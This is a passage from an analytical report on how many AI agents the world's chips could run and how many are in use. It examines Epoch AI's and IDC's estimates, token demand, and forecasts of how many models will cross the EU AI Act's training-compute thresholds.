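|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 15.6 |
| Operations per token halve each year | 2 | 1 | 5 | 125 |
| The same, but each agent uses four times the tokens | 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Models double in size and agents use twice the tokens | 0.5 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

In the third case the number of agents only doubles in three years, so multiplying today's number by the growth in compute would give a forecast eight times too high. In the last case the number of agents falls every year, although each one does more.

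Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, because better chips raised the formula's efficiency term by a factor of 1.8. But Li holds each agent's workload constant in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If each agent had also needed three times as many tokens by the end of that year, the chips could have run only 1.5 times as many agents as a year earlier.

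Efficiency grows much faster for agents of a fixed ability. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a finding by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from chip performance per dollar, which improves 1.49-fold a year and is already included in the growth in compute. Dividing it out leaves a factor of about 9. If prices have followed costs, the world could run about 22 times as many agents of the same ability each year as the year before. People who always switch to the strongest model get much less of this gain, so the number of agents can grow at very different rates depending on whether their ability is held fixed.

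### From OpenAI's chips to 7 million digital workers

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 how many digital workers OpenAI's hardware could supply. Using reports in The Information, it put OpenAI's total capacity at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, with about 44% of that, or 480,000, running models rather than training them. It calculated that the chips running models could do about 10^25 operations a day. That is about 12% of their peak 8-bit output, within the 5% to 30% utilisation range it assumed. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so these chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

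Epoch AI made a second estimate from usage figures. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier. Epoch AI extended that growth by three months to get 4 billion messages a day, assumed 4,000 tokens per message, and added a quarter for customers who connect their own software to the model. The result was about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining it with the first estimate gave a median of 19 trillion.

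Epoch AI thought this was plausible because Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. The comparison is weakened because this count very likely includes the text the models read as well as the text they wrote, as Epoch AI noted of a later Google figure. If the models read eight tokens for each one they wrote, Google's output was less than 4 trillion tokens a day.

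People think at about 380 words a minute, which is roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day equals the output of about 80 million digital workers. But a GPT-5 token may achieve less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used results from METR, which tests AI models on tasks with known human completion times. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so the same daily output equals 2.4 to 24 million workers.

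Epoch AI's combined median was 7 million agents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom. Compute growing 2.5 times a year would take more than seven years to increase that much, so in a forecast for 2028, the uncertainty about the starting number is larger than anything a growth rate could add.

Better data on OpenAI's chips would hardly narrow the interval. With every other input unchanged, Epoch AI's later figure of 1.7 million H100e would raise the median only from 7 million agents to about 11 million.

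### How much compute equals one person?

Some forecasters divide compute by the estimated processing speed of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day could run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its median of 7 million is only 70 times larger than 100,000. The two estimates differ partly because the brain method counts brains that work around the clock. The same compute equals about 350,000 workers on eight-hour days, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

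The table applies each yardstick to the same 10^25 operations and 19 trillion tokens a day.

| Yardstick for a working day | Operations per working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at human thinking speed | 1.3 × 10^17 | 79 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, fewest tokens | 4.2 × 10^17 | 24 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, most tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 2.4 million |
| Eight hours of a human brain | 2.9 × 10^19 | 350,000 |

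The highest result is about 230 times the lowest, and the whole difference comes from how much computation is counted as one human working day. METR's tasks provide the best evidence of the three yardsticks because they show how much computation a model used to do a piece of work. But they cover only software, and GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. The brain method assumes that AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. That could be true of some future system, but it isn't based on measurements of present ones, and the brain's computing speed is very uncertain.

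A forecaster can also start from a training run, since the chips that trained a model can afterwards run copies of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, while running the model takes about two. If the chips reach the same utilisation in both jobs, a cluster that trained a model on D tokens in T seconds can process

3 × D / T tokens per second

The number of parameters cancels out. Suppose a cluster trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. It could process 5.2 million tokens a second when running that model, enough for 520,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Chips usually reach lower utilisation when they generate text, which reduces the number of copies. But a company may own many more chips than it used for one training run, and it can rent others, so the estimate can easily be too low.

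The number of copies also depends on how fast they run. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its compute, mostly using specialised inference chips. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. The estimate is based on memory bandwidth and assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency.

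A million such copies would generate about 58 trillion tokens a day, three times Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. That output equals 240 million digital workers when measured by thinking speed, but only 7 to 72 million when measured by the tokens needed for METR's tasks. The company in AI 2027 could also run something like 50 million copies at human speed. The two forecasts differ on what human speed is, since AI 2027's figures imply ten words a second and Epoch AI's imply about six.

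AI 2027's figure doesn't require a large increase in output per chip. Its projections give the leading company 15 to 20 million H100e, so 6% is about a million, and each H100e would generate roughly 560 to 740 tokens a second. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2025 imply about 460. The bolder assumption is that a superintelligent model would need so little computation per token.

### From memory shipments to frontier agents

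Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate covers the whole industry. According to Epoch AI, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million concurrent agents using frontier models, the most capable ones available. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe the calculation:

1. Project shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make.
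2. Work out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that memory could supply.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at the same time.

An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming agents Codex and Claude Code. The last step is difficult for frontier models because developers rarely disclose the size of these models. Epoch AI's inputs include the hourly cost of running an agent and serving benchmarks, which measure how much work real hardware gets through.

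With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the projected chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 11 to 58 times as many. Li and Bye reach this number with their central hardware assumption, so more memory or a smaller model would raise it, although Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound.

Li and Bye then convert agents into full-time employees by counting hours. A full-time employee works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, so an agent that never stops counts as 4.2 employees. The frontier agents would match the hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, and the DeepSeek agents would match those of 8 billion. This conversion includes hours an agent spends on a task it can't solve, whereas the 2025 estimate for OpenAI was meant to measure how much work the tokens could do.

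The amount of text an agent handles matters about as much as the choice of model. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated at the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of global computing capacity. Epoch assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and that users would accept no less than 35 tokens a second. Dividing the totals by 35 gives the largest number of sessions that could run at once.

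| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Sessions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 (typical programming agent) | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 (long programming session) | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips running the same model can serve 40 times as many sessions in the first row as in the last. A forecast of the number of agents that doesn't specify how much they read leaves out a factor as large as four years of growth in compute.

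The compute needed per agent, c, also depends on how many agents share the hardware. To produce a token, a rack of 72 chips has to read Kimi K2.6's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory, but one reading serves every session on the rack. In Epoch AI's theoretical model, adding sessions with short inputs raises total output until there are about 870. After that, the chips' arithmetic speed is the limit, and extra sessions only slow the others down. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, this happens at about 130 sessions.

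Real hardware also falls well short of its specifications. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and found that the model's theoretical speeds were five times too high on average. The final estimates assume that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth.

The estimate for long sessions is probably too low, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. A working agent mostly rereads text that the chips have already processed and stored. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, such text makes up more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Reusing the stored text saves most of the arithmetic, but storing it still takes up memory.

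Direct measurements could replace some of these assumptions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, has a benchmark that measures how many agents a type of chip can serve per megawatt. A forecaster could multiply that number by a company's power capacity to estimate how many agents it could run, without using H100e or operations per token.

### Is demand for tokens outgrowing supply?

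Hardware limits the number of agents only if people want to run more of them than it can support. Epoch AI thinks they soon will. It estimates that the supply of tokens, for a model of constant size, grows 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. Nobody measures demand for such a model directly, so Epoch AI uses rough substitutes. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year. The total for all providers, which the newsletter Exponential View puts at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, has been growing at about the same rate.

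Epoch AI estimates current demand by looking at programmers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which implies about a million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If 47% of all software engineers used AI at Meta's average rate, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second, or about 4 billion if they each spent Apple's $300 limit.

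The table applies the formula for one total overtaking another to Epoch AI's ranges, treating both as values for the end of 2025. The growth rates are tenfold a year for demand and 3.4-fold a year for supply.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Years until demand exceeds supply, high demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 25,000 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 128,000 | Already exceeded | 0.8 |

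The shortage could have begun before 2026, or it could begin as late as 2030. The supply figures leave out older chips and those from other makers. If counting them raised supply 2.5-fold, in line with their share of computing capacity, every date would be ten months later.

The growth rate of demand is less certain than the table suggests. The tenfold figure counts all tokens that models of any size read or write, but Epoch AI applies it to the output of one large model. If most of the added tokens come from small models or from stored text, demand for computing capacity grows more slowly than the token count. Tom's Hardware reports, for example, that agents' use of OpenRouter grew 14-fold in the six months to August 2026, to 7.3 trillion tokens, while human use grew 2.8-fold to 1.4 trillion. But if more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from stored text, fewer than 1.1 trillion were new,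 which is below the human total.

Goldman Sachs expects much slower growth. According to Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks*, the bank estimated that token use would rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, to about 120 quadrillion a month. That is 2.2-fold a year, so spare capacity would increase every year if supply kept growing 3.4-fold a year. The forecast also implies that token use in 2026 is 5 quadrillion a month, while Exponential View's estimate comes to more than 13 quadrillion. If token use started at the higher figure and grew tenfold a year, it would reach Goldman Sachs's 2030 total in less than twelve months.

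There is already some evidence of a compute shortage. Anthropic has reduced users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Smaller models need less compute per token, so the available compute would run more agents than a calculation for one large model suggests.

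### Capacity is not deployment

These estimates describe how many agents the available chips could run. Forecasting how many will be at work requires further assumptions about how people will use the chips.

The range of 33 to 171 million agents assumes that all the projected hardware runs agents, day and night. In a separate calculation of possible revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. That share could support 7 to 34 million agents. If those agents ran only during a 40-hour working week, they would use less than a quarter of this capacity. Slow data center construction could also delay when the chips start running.

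Models also have to be good enough for people to give them the work, even when they cost less than a person. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, while the engineer might earn $50 to $100 for it. But many jobs include tasks that AI can't yet do at any price. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it had tried on real tasks from its own work met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

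According to Li and Bye's revenue figures, using 20% of the compute for paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, while leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. That $1 trillion would pay for roughly 4% to 8% of the total capacity, or between 1 and 13 million agents, depending on how the ends of the revenue and agent ranges are paired. Lower prices would let the same money pay for more agents, and developers can use some of the remaining chips for their own research. But if customers' spending doesn't grow much faster than it has so far, most of the 33 to 171 million agents will have no paying customers.

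## How are agents in use counted and forecast?

Chips limit how many agents could run, but the number running depends on how many agents people set up and how much they use them. No official register of agents exists, so the available numbers come from research firms, companies that sell agents and surveys of their customers. These sources count different things as agents.

### What counts as one agent?

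The American bank Wells Fargo has an agent that looks up procedures for its staff. According to Microsoft (2025), which sells software for building such agents, the agent serves 35,000 bankers and has cut search time from ten minutes to 30 seconds. Suppose each banker asks it ten questions in an eight-hour day and each question keeps it busy for 30 seconds. The table shows how many agents the bank has, depending on the unit used to count them.

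| What counts as one agent | Number |
|---|---|
| A configured program | 1 |
| A session running at a given moment, on average | 365 |
| A user account with access | 35,000 |
| A session started during the day | 350,000 |

All four counts have a use. A security team needs the number of programs, because each program has its own access to the bank's data. An electricity planner needs the number of sessions running at once, and the capacity estimates for AI chips are also for this number. A vendor that charges per user will probably report accounts, and OpenAI's figures for Codex are also counts of users.

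The counts also grow at different rates. If the bankers ask twice as many questions, the number of sessions doubles but the number of programs stays at one. If the bank splits its agent into five, one for each department, the number of programs rises to five although the work is the same.

Agents built into other software are even harder to count. If a vendor adds an agent to sales software that 5,000 companies use, that could count as one agent, 5,000 agents, or one for every salesperson with a licence.

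The most widely quoted forecasts come from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm. In an article for Chinese readers in early 2026, IDC divided business agents into four types:

- in-application agents, which are built into existing software
- custom-configured agents, which employees put together without writing much code
- standalone agents, which work across several systems
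- bespoke agents, which developers build from scratch for one organisation

In-application agents are the most widely used type today, but IDC expects custom-configured agents to be the most numerous by 2030. An employee can make a custom-configured agent quickly and never open it again, so the number of agents created could be far higher than the number in use.

IDC's July 2026 report therefore counts "daily active agents", which 钛媒体's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* (2026) describes as agents that enter business processes, complete tasks and create value each day. This measure leaves out abandoned agents but doesn't define where one agent ends and the next begins, so the Wells Fargo agent could still count as one or as several hundred.

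### IDC's forecasts

The forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028 became well known when Microsoft quoted it at its Build conference in May 2025. A footnote to Microsoft's announcement cites an "Info Snapshot" from the same month by the research firm IDC, sponsored by Microsoft. The announcement gives no starting number and doesn't define an agent. ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* (2025) then presented the figure as Microsoft's own expectation, without mentioning IDC or the sponsorship.

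IDC has since published several other forecasts. *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025), published in August, predicted a tenfold increase in the number and complexity of third-party and custom-built agents over five years. In December, *Agent Adoption* (2025) introduced a new model that forecasts more than 1 billion actively deployed agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025.

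The December forecast of more than 1 billion agents, a 40-fold increase in four years, implies a base of about 25 million agents in 2025 (1 billion divided by 40). The number of agents would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year (40^(1/4)). IDC later published a base of 28.6 million. Forty times that is 1.14 billion, which is consistent with "more than 1 billion".

| Forecast published | Starting number | Forecast | Growth factor a year |
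|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, sponsored by Microsoft | Not given | 1.3 billion by 2028 | Unknown |
| August 2025 | Not given | 10 times as many in five years | 1.6 |
| December 2025 | About 25 million in 2025 (calculated) | Over 1 billion by 2029 | 2.5 |
| Early 2026 | 28.6 million in 2025 | 2.2 billion by 2030 | 2.4 |
| July 2026 | 79.4 million in 2026 | 2.2 billion by 2030 | 2.3 |

The August forecast covers fewer types of agent than the later ones, which may explain some of its lower growth. The last three rows agree well with each other but not with the sponsored figure of 1.3 billion agents in 2028. They imply 390 to 470 million, about a third as many, depending on how growth is spread over the years. To get from 79.4 million in 2026 to 1.3 billion in 2028, the number of agents would have to quadruple each year.

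The two forecasts differ less when compared by date. Under the later figures, the world passes 1.3 billion agents a little over a year after 2028. The forecasts may also define an agent differently, which would make the comparison less meaningful.

### Where does the base come from?

IDC's December article describes the model as a way to track adoption by type of agent, but doesn't explain how IDC counted the agents of 2025. *Completing the agentic journey*, a slide presentation from that September (Villars, Loomis and colleagues, 2025), breaks "the 'how many agents' question" into the business areas that companies want to cover, the tasks within each area, the applications they convert and the answers they need. IDC therefore seems to have built its estimate from surveys and assumptions rather than by counting existing agents.

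The slides also show that some of the starting values were low. IDC expected agent-enhanced software to rise from 3% of enterprise applications in 2025 to 30% in 2027. That tenfold increase can't be repeated, because the share can't exceed 100%.

Microsoft's figures give a rough idea of how uncertain the base is. Its customers created more than 1 million custom agents in one quarter of early 2025, up 130% from the quarter before. They would have created about 4 million that year if they continued at 1 million a quarter, or about 21 million if the number kept rising by 130% a quarter, which is most of IDC's base for the whole world. Neither total measures how many of these agents people still used in December.

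If the true base were half or twice IDC's figure, the same growth would give 1.1 billion or 4.4 billion agents in 2030.

IDC gives sensible reasons to expect the number of agents to grow fast, but they don't explain why it should grow 2.4-fold a year rather than 1.6-fold or 4-fold. IDC found that 40% of US enterprises and 27% of Chinese ones had agents in production by late 2025. Software makers are adding agents to products that companies already own, and employees can build others without programming. Common standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents connect to outside tools and data, also make new agents easier to set up. For China, IDC also cites government support and cheaper, better domestic models, according to Yicai Global's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports*.

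Forecasts for China are similar. TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million active agents in 2026, so the projected rise is again about 40-fold in four years. At IDC's growth rate of 135% a year, a factor of 2.35, the total would reach only about 151 million by 2030, almost a quarter less than 197 million.

### Testing the forecast against its own token figures

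IDC's model also projects what the agents of 2029 will do. A slide by Perilli (2026), in *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, sets three more numbers beside the billion agents: 217 billion actions a day, 3.7 trillion tokens a day, and a delivery cost of more than $68 billion, which IDC's article gives as an annual figure. Simple division, using a round billion agents, gives

- 217 actions per agent per day
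- 3,700 tokens per agent per day
- 17 tokens per action
- about $50 per million tokens

Seventeen tokens are about 13 words, too few for an agent to read a short email, let alone reply to it. At Epoch AI's minimum acceptable speed of 35 tokens a second, a session would write 3,700 tokens in less than two minutes. Apple's reported spending limit works out at $12 per million output tokens, which also looks wrong.

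The problem may be the unit. IDC's article gives the unit as "TeraTokens/Calls", and a note on Perilli's later slides defines a TeraToken as a trillion "tokens/calls". A call is one request from a program to a model or another service, and it can involve thousands of tokens. If the 3.7 trillion are mostly calls, each action takes about 17 of them, which is believable for a task with several steps.

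Measured token use also suggests that IDC isn't counting tokens the way AI companies do. Google was already processing about 32 trillion a day in July 2025, more than eight times what IDC expects from all the world's agents four years later. That comparison is loose, because Google's total includes searches, chats and other uses unrelated to business agents. Meta's figure is stronger evidence. Its employees used about 2 trillion tokens a day, and one company's staff are unlikely to use more than half as many tokens as a billion agents.

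The IDC article from early 2026 gives quite different token figures. The table lists them beside the 2029 figures, all converted to yearly totals.

| | 2025 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents | 28.6 million | Over 1 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Actions or tasks a year | 44 billion | 79 trillion | 415 trillion |
| Tokens a year | 0.5 trillion | 1,350 trillion | 153 million trillion |
| Tokens per action | 11 | 17 | 368,000 |

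The figures for agents and actions are consistent with each other. Between 2029 and 2030, the number of agents about doubles and the number of actions grows fivefold, in line with their growth in earlier years. Tokens, however, would increase 113,000-fold over the same year. The 2025 token figure can't be right either, since Google alone was processing half a trillion tokens about every 23 minutes that July. The 2030 token total is roughly 100 times what Goldman Sachs expects for all token use that year.

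Even the growth rate that IDC gives for tokens, 3,418% a year, doesn't match its own endpoints, which imply about 4,900%.

The gap would be smaller if IDC's 2029 figure counted calls. If tokens grew at a constant rate from IDC's 2025 figure to its 2030 figure, agents would use about 8 quadrillion a day in 2029, or some 2,300 for each of the 3.7 trillion calls, which is a reasonable size for a call. But this calculation relies on the impossible 2025 figure, so reading the 2029 figure as calls is only a guess at what IDC meant.

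The forecast of a billion agents could still be right. IDC could correct the token figures without changing the number of agents, and it may well have estimated the two separately. But the token figures can't support the forecast, and a planner who used them to estimate how many chips the agents will need could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

The cost estimate looks low too. According to IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026), an IDC survey found that enterprises budget an average of nearly $118,000 a month for inference, or $1.4 million a year. At that rate, 48,000 enterprises would together spend $68 billion a year, three years before the forecast date. The survey probably leaves out small firms, and what customers pay isn't the same as what delivery costs, but a billion agents would probably be spread across many more than 48,000 companies.

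The number of tasks agents carry out may matter more than the number of agents. IDC's figures imply that an average agent carried out about four tasks a day in 2025 and will carry out over 500 in 2030. Over that period, the number of agents grows 77-fold and the number of tasks more than 9,000-fold. If IDC is right, a forecast that counts only agents leaves out most of the growth in agent activity.

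### Who publishes these numbers, and why

Microsoft sells Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, and used the 1.3 billion figure in its announcement to explain why the tool would become more valuable. IDC sells research to technology companies. In April 2026, *IDC Highlights New AI Research at Directions 2026* (Whalen, 2026) announced new research programmes for subscribers, including one on agentic AI platforms. It also forecast that agent deployments would reach "the billions" by 2029, although IDC's model projected just over one billion for that year.

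Baidu, the Chinese internet company, has a similar interest. In May 2026 its chief executive, Robin Li, proposed daily active agents as the industry's main measure, at a conference where Baidu (2026) also introduced a range of agent products. 钛媒体's *李彦宏首提以“日活智能体数”衡量智能经济* (2026) reported in July that Baidu would publish a white paper on the measure with IDC. Two days later IDC released a report on daily active agents, which is the source of its estimate of 79.4 million agents for 2026. *从Token到DAA，百度重算Agent这笔账* (郑, 2026) notes that Baidu was showing several of its agents at the same event.

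Li makes a good case for counting agents that finish useful work. He says tokens are a cost, and measuring the industry by them rewards waste. An agent that needs a million tokens for a job looks ten times as impressive as one that needs 100,000, though the customer gets the same result. The agent count is closer to what a business wants to know, but it is just as easy to inflate, because a company can divide one agent into ten.

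Li also predicted that the world could eventually have more than 10 billion daily active agents. He gave no date, so the prediction can't be proved wrong. If the number kept multiplying by 2.3 each year from IDC's estimate for 2026, it would reach 10 billion in about 2032.

It's hard to tell how much these interests affect the numbers. The forecast that Microsoft sponsored is about three times as high as the one IDC's own model implies. A sponsor's preference for large numbers could explain the gap, but so could different definitions. The work with Baidu doesn't seem to have raised IDC's forecast, since IDC had already published the figures of 28.6 million for 2025 and 2.2 billion for 2030 in its article at the start of the year, months before Li proposed his measure.

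### Why a share of firms isn't a number of agents

Surveys usually ask whether a company uses agents. The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share grew by a factor of 1.5, while IDC's count of active agents grew by a factor of 2.8 from 2025 to 2026. Both can be right, because

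agents = number of firms × share using agents × agents per firm that uses them

and McKinsey's figures cover only the middle term. An invented example shows how much the last term can matter. Among 1,000 large firms, 270 have 50 agents each, which makes 13,500. A year later 130 more firms have joined them with five agents each. If the older users haven't changed, the total is 14,150, a rise of 5%. If they have doubled their agents to 100 each, the total is 27,650, a rise of 105%. The survey result is the same in both cases.

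A few heavy users can account for most of the agents in use. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. If a company like that joined the 1,000 firms, the share of firms using agents would hardly change, but its agents would outnumber those of all the others combined. Sessions running at once aren't the same as configured agents, though, and Anthropic is unusual because it makes the models its agents run on. Epoch AI has estimated how many frontier agents the world's chips could run with the memory shipped through 2027, and 30,000 is about 0.1% of the low end of that estimate.

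The share of enterprises using agents depends on what the survey asks. In the IDC survey that IT-Online describes, 95.4% of enterprises had deployed agents by July 2026, more than twice McKinsey's 40%. A company that uses one agent to sort invoices has deployed agents, but it would probably not say it is scaling them. IDC's earlier figures, 40% for American enterprises and 27% for Chinese ones, were less than a year old at the time, so a forecaster who calculated a growth rate from them to the 95.4% would probably be measuring a change in the question or the sample, as with the US Census Bureau's survey.

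The enterprises in IDC's survey used agents in an average of 11 production workflows. This only approximates the number of agents per firm, because several agents can share a workflow and one agent can serve many. At one agent per workflow, it would take about 7.2 million enterprises to account for the 79.4 million agents that IDC expected for 2026. The surveyed companies, with inference budgets of $1.4 million a year, can't be typical of a group that large.

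Since 95.4% of these enterprises already use agents, that share can hardly rise. IDC forecasts that the number of agents will grow 28-fold between 2026 and 2030. That growth would have to come from smaller companies that don't yet use agents, or from existing users adding many more. If it came entirely from existing users, an enterprise with 11 agents in 2026 would need about 300 by 2030.

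## How many models will pass a fixed training-compute threshold?

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Both thresholds stay fixed while training runs grow, so each rule would cover more models every year.

An older threshold shows how quickly the count can rise. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, with another 94 that had probably passed it. A training run of that size was among the largest in the world in 2017, but less than a hundredth the size of the largest by 2024.

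### Why the count outpaces the number of models built

Suppose that developers release the same number of models every year, and that the models' sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. As many models then fall between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest run as between a tenth and the largest run itself. The number of new models above the threshold each year is

n × log₁₀(L / X)

where L is the compute of the largest run, X is the threshold and n is the number of models in each factor of ten.

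In an invented example, n is 10 and the largest run starts at ten times the threshold, so ten new models exceed the threshold in the first year. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, 17 new models exceed it in the second year, 24 in the third and 31 in the fourth, which brings the running total to 82. The yearly count rises even though developers build no more models each year, because the threshold sits lower in the range of model sizes.

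The largest training run grows 125-fold over those years, but the running total of models grows only about eightfold. The growth factor enters the formula as a logarithm, so the number of new models per year rises by a constant amount (seven in the example). The running total therefore rises roughly with the square of time, which is faster than linear growth but slower than exponential growth.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

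In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning start from the total amount of compute and work down to individual models. They fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers models that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, state of the art or historically important. The forecast has four steps:

1. Project the compute used for all AI work, with median growth of 4.1 times a year.
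2. Assign 40% of it to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
4. Divide the training compute among sizes as developers did in the past, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the largest and about 9% to the next factor of ten. Then draw models at random until they use up each share.

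They ran this 1,000 times. The table gives the median running totals, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The simple formula explains these results well. If each tenfold range of sizes gets ten times as much compute as the range below it, every range contains the same number of models. That number is ln 10 / s, or about 2.3 / s, where s is the largest run's share of training compute. At 16%, the middle of the assumed range for s on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold range contains about 15 models. With compute growing 4.1 times a year, the number of new models should rise by about nine each year (15 × log₁₀ 4.1). The medians in the first column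 imply 22, 32, 40 and 48 new models.

The number of models depends only on the logarithm of growth, so errors in the growth rate affect this forecast much less than a forecast of the compute stock. The rate of 4.1 is a weighted average of 6.3, the past growth in the database's training compute, and 3.4, which comes from AI 2027. Kumar and Manning give the AI 2027 rate three times the weight of the historical one. When they weighted the two equally, the median for 2028 rose to 195, and when they gave the historical rate only a tenth of the weight, it fell to 150. Equal weighting produces nearly four times as much compute by 2028 as the one-tenth weighting, but only 30% more models.

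This tolerance matters because AI 2027 gives 3.4 as the growth of the leading company's compute, not the world's. Kumar and Manning treat the company's rising share of the compute stock as a rising share going to AI work in general. Replacing 3.4 with the world figure of 2.25 lowers the average to about 3.3. The 2028 median then falls from 165 to about 140 by the simple formula.

The assumed spread of model sizes matters more than the growth estimate. The database misses many smaller models, and by 2028 a model of 10^25 FLOP will count as small. To account for this, Kumar and Manning tried assigning each tenfold range of model sizes only three to five times as much compute as the range below it, instead of about ten times. The median forecast rose to 359 models, with a 90% interval of 205 to 637. A regulator would therefore learn more from a better survey of mid-sized models than from a better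 estimate of growth.

The forecast also differs from the number of models that the AI Act will regulate. It includes video generators, which may not qualify as general-purpose, and models that developers release only outside Europe. It leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may have duties of their own.

### How good is the check against 2024?

The method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. Kumar and Manning fitted the trends without 2024 data, but they set the size of that year's largest run to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the figure of 23 is not a prediction from earlier data alone.

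The simple formula shows roughly how much that helped. Total training compute in the database was 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. Growth of 4.1 times a year puts the 2024 total at about 5.5 × 10^26, of which GPT-4o's run is 7%. The formula then gives 33 models for each factor of ten in compute, and about 19 new models above the threshold. Adding the four from 2023 gives 23, which matches the published result. If the largest run's share could be anything from 5% to 50%, as in the forecasts for later years, the same calculation gives between 11 and 24 models, and 18 at the middle of the range. So the method would probably have come within a factor of two of the right answer without GPT-4o's share, but the near-perfect match depends heavily on that number, which comes from the year being predicted.

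The count of 24 isn't exact either. Epoch AI later listed 33 models above the threshold and put six of them at 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It said it couldn't confidently rule out another 22 models. For one of the six, Inflection-2.5, the developer's statements pointed to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI included the model because it outperformed a predecessor known to have used 10^25 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning also applied the method to 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% interval. This supports the method less than it seems to, because they had chosen the ranges for the main inputs by looking at those same years. In addition, a third of the intervals for fixed thresholds contained only zero, because no model had yet reached those sizes. Some of the other intervals were wide. The interval for models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2023 ran from 36 to 128, and the observed count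 was 54.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

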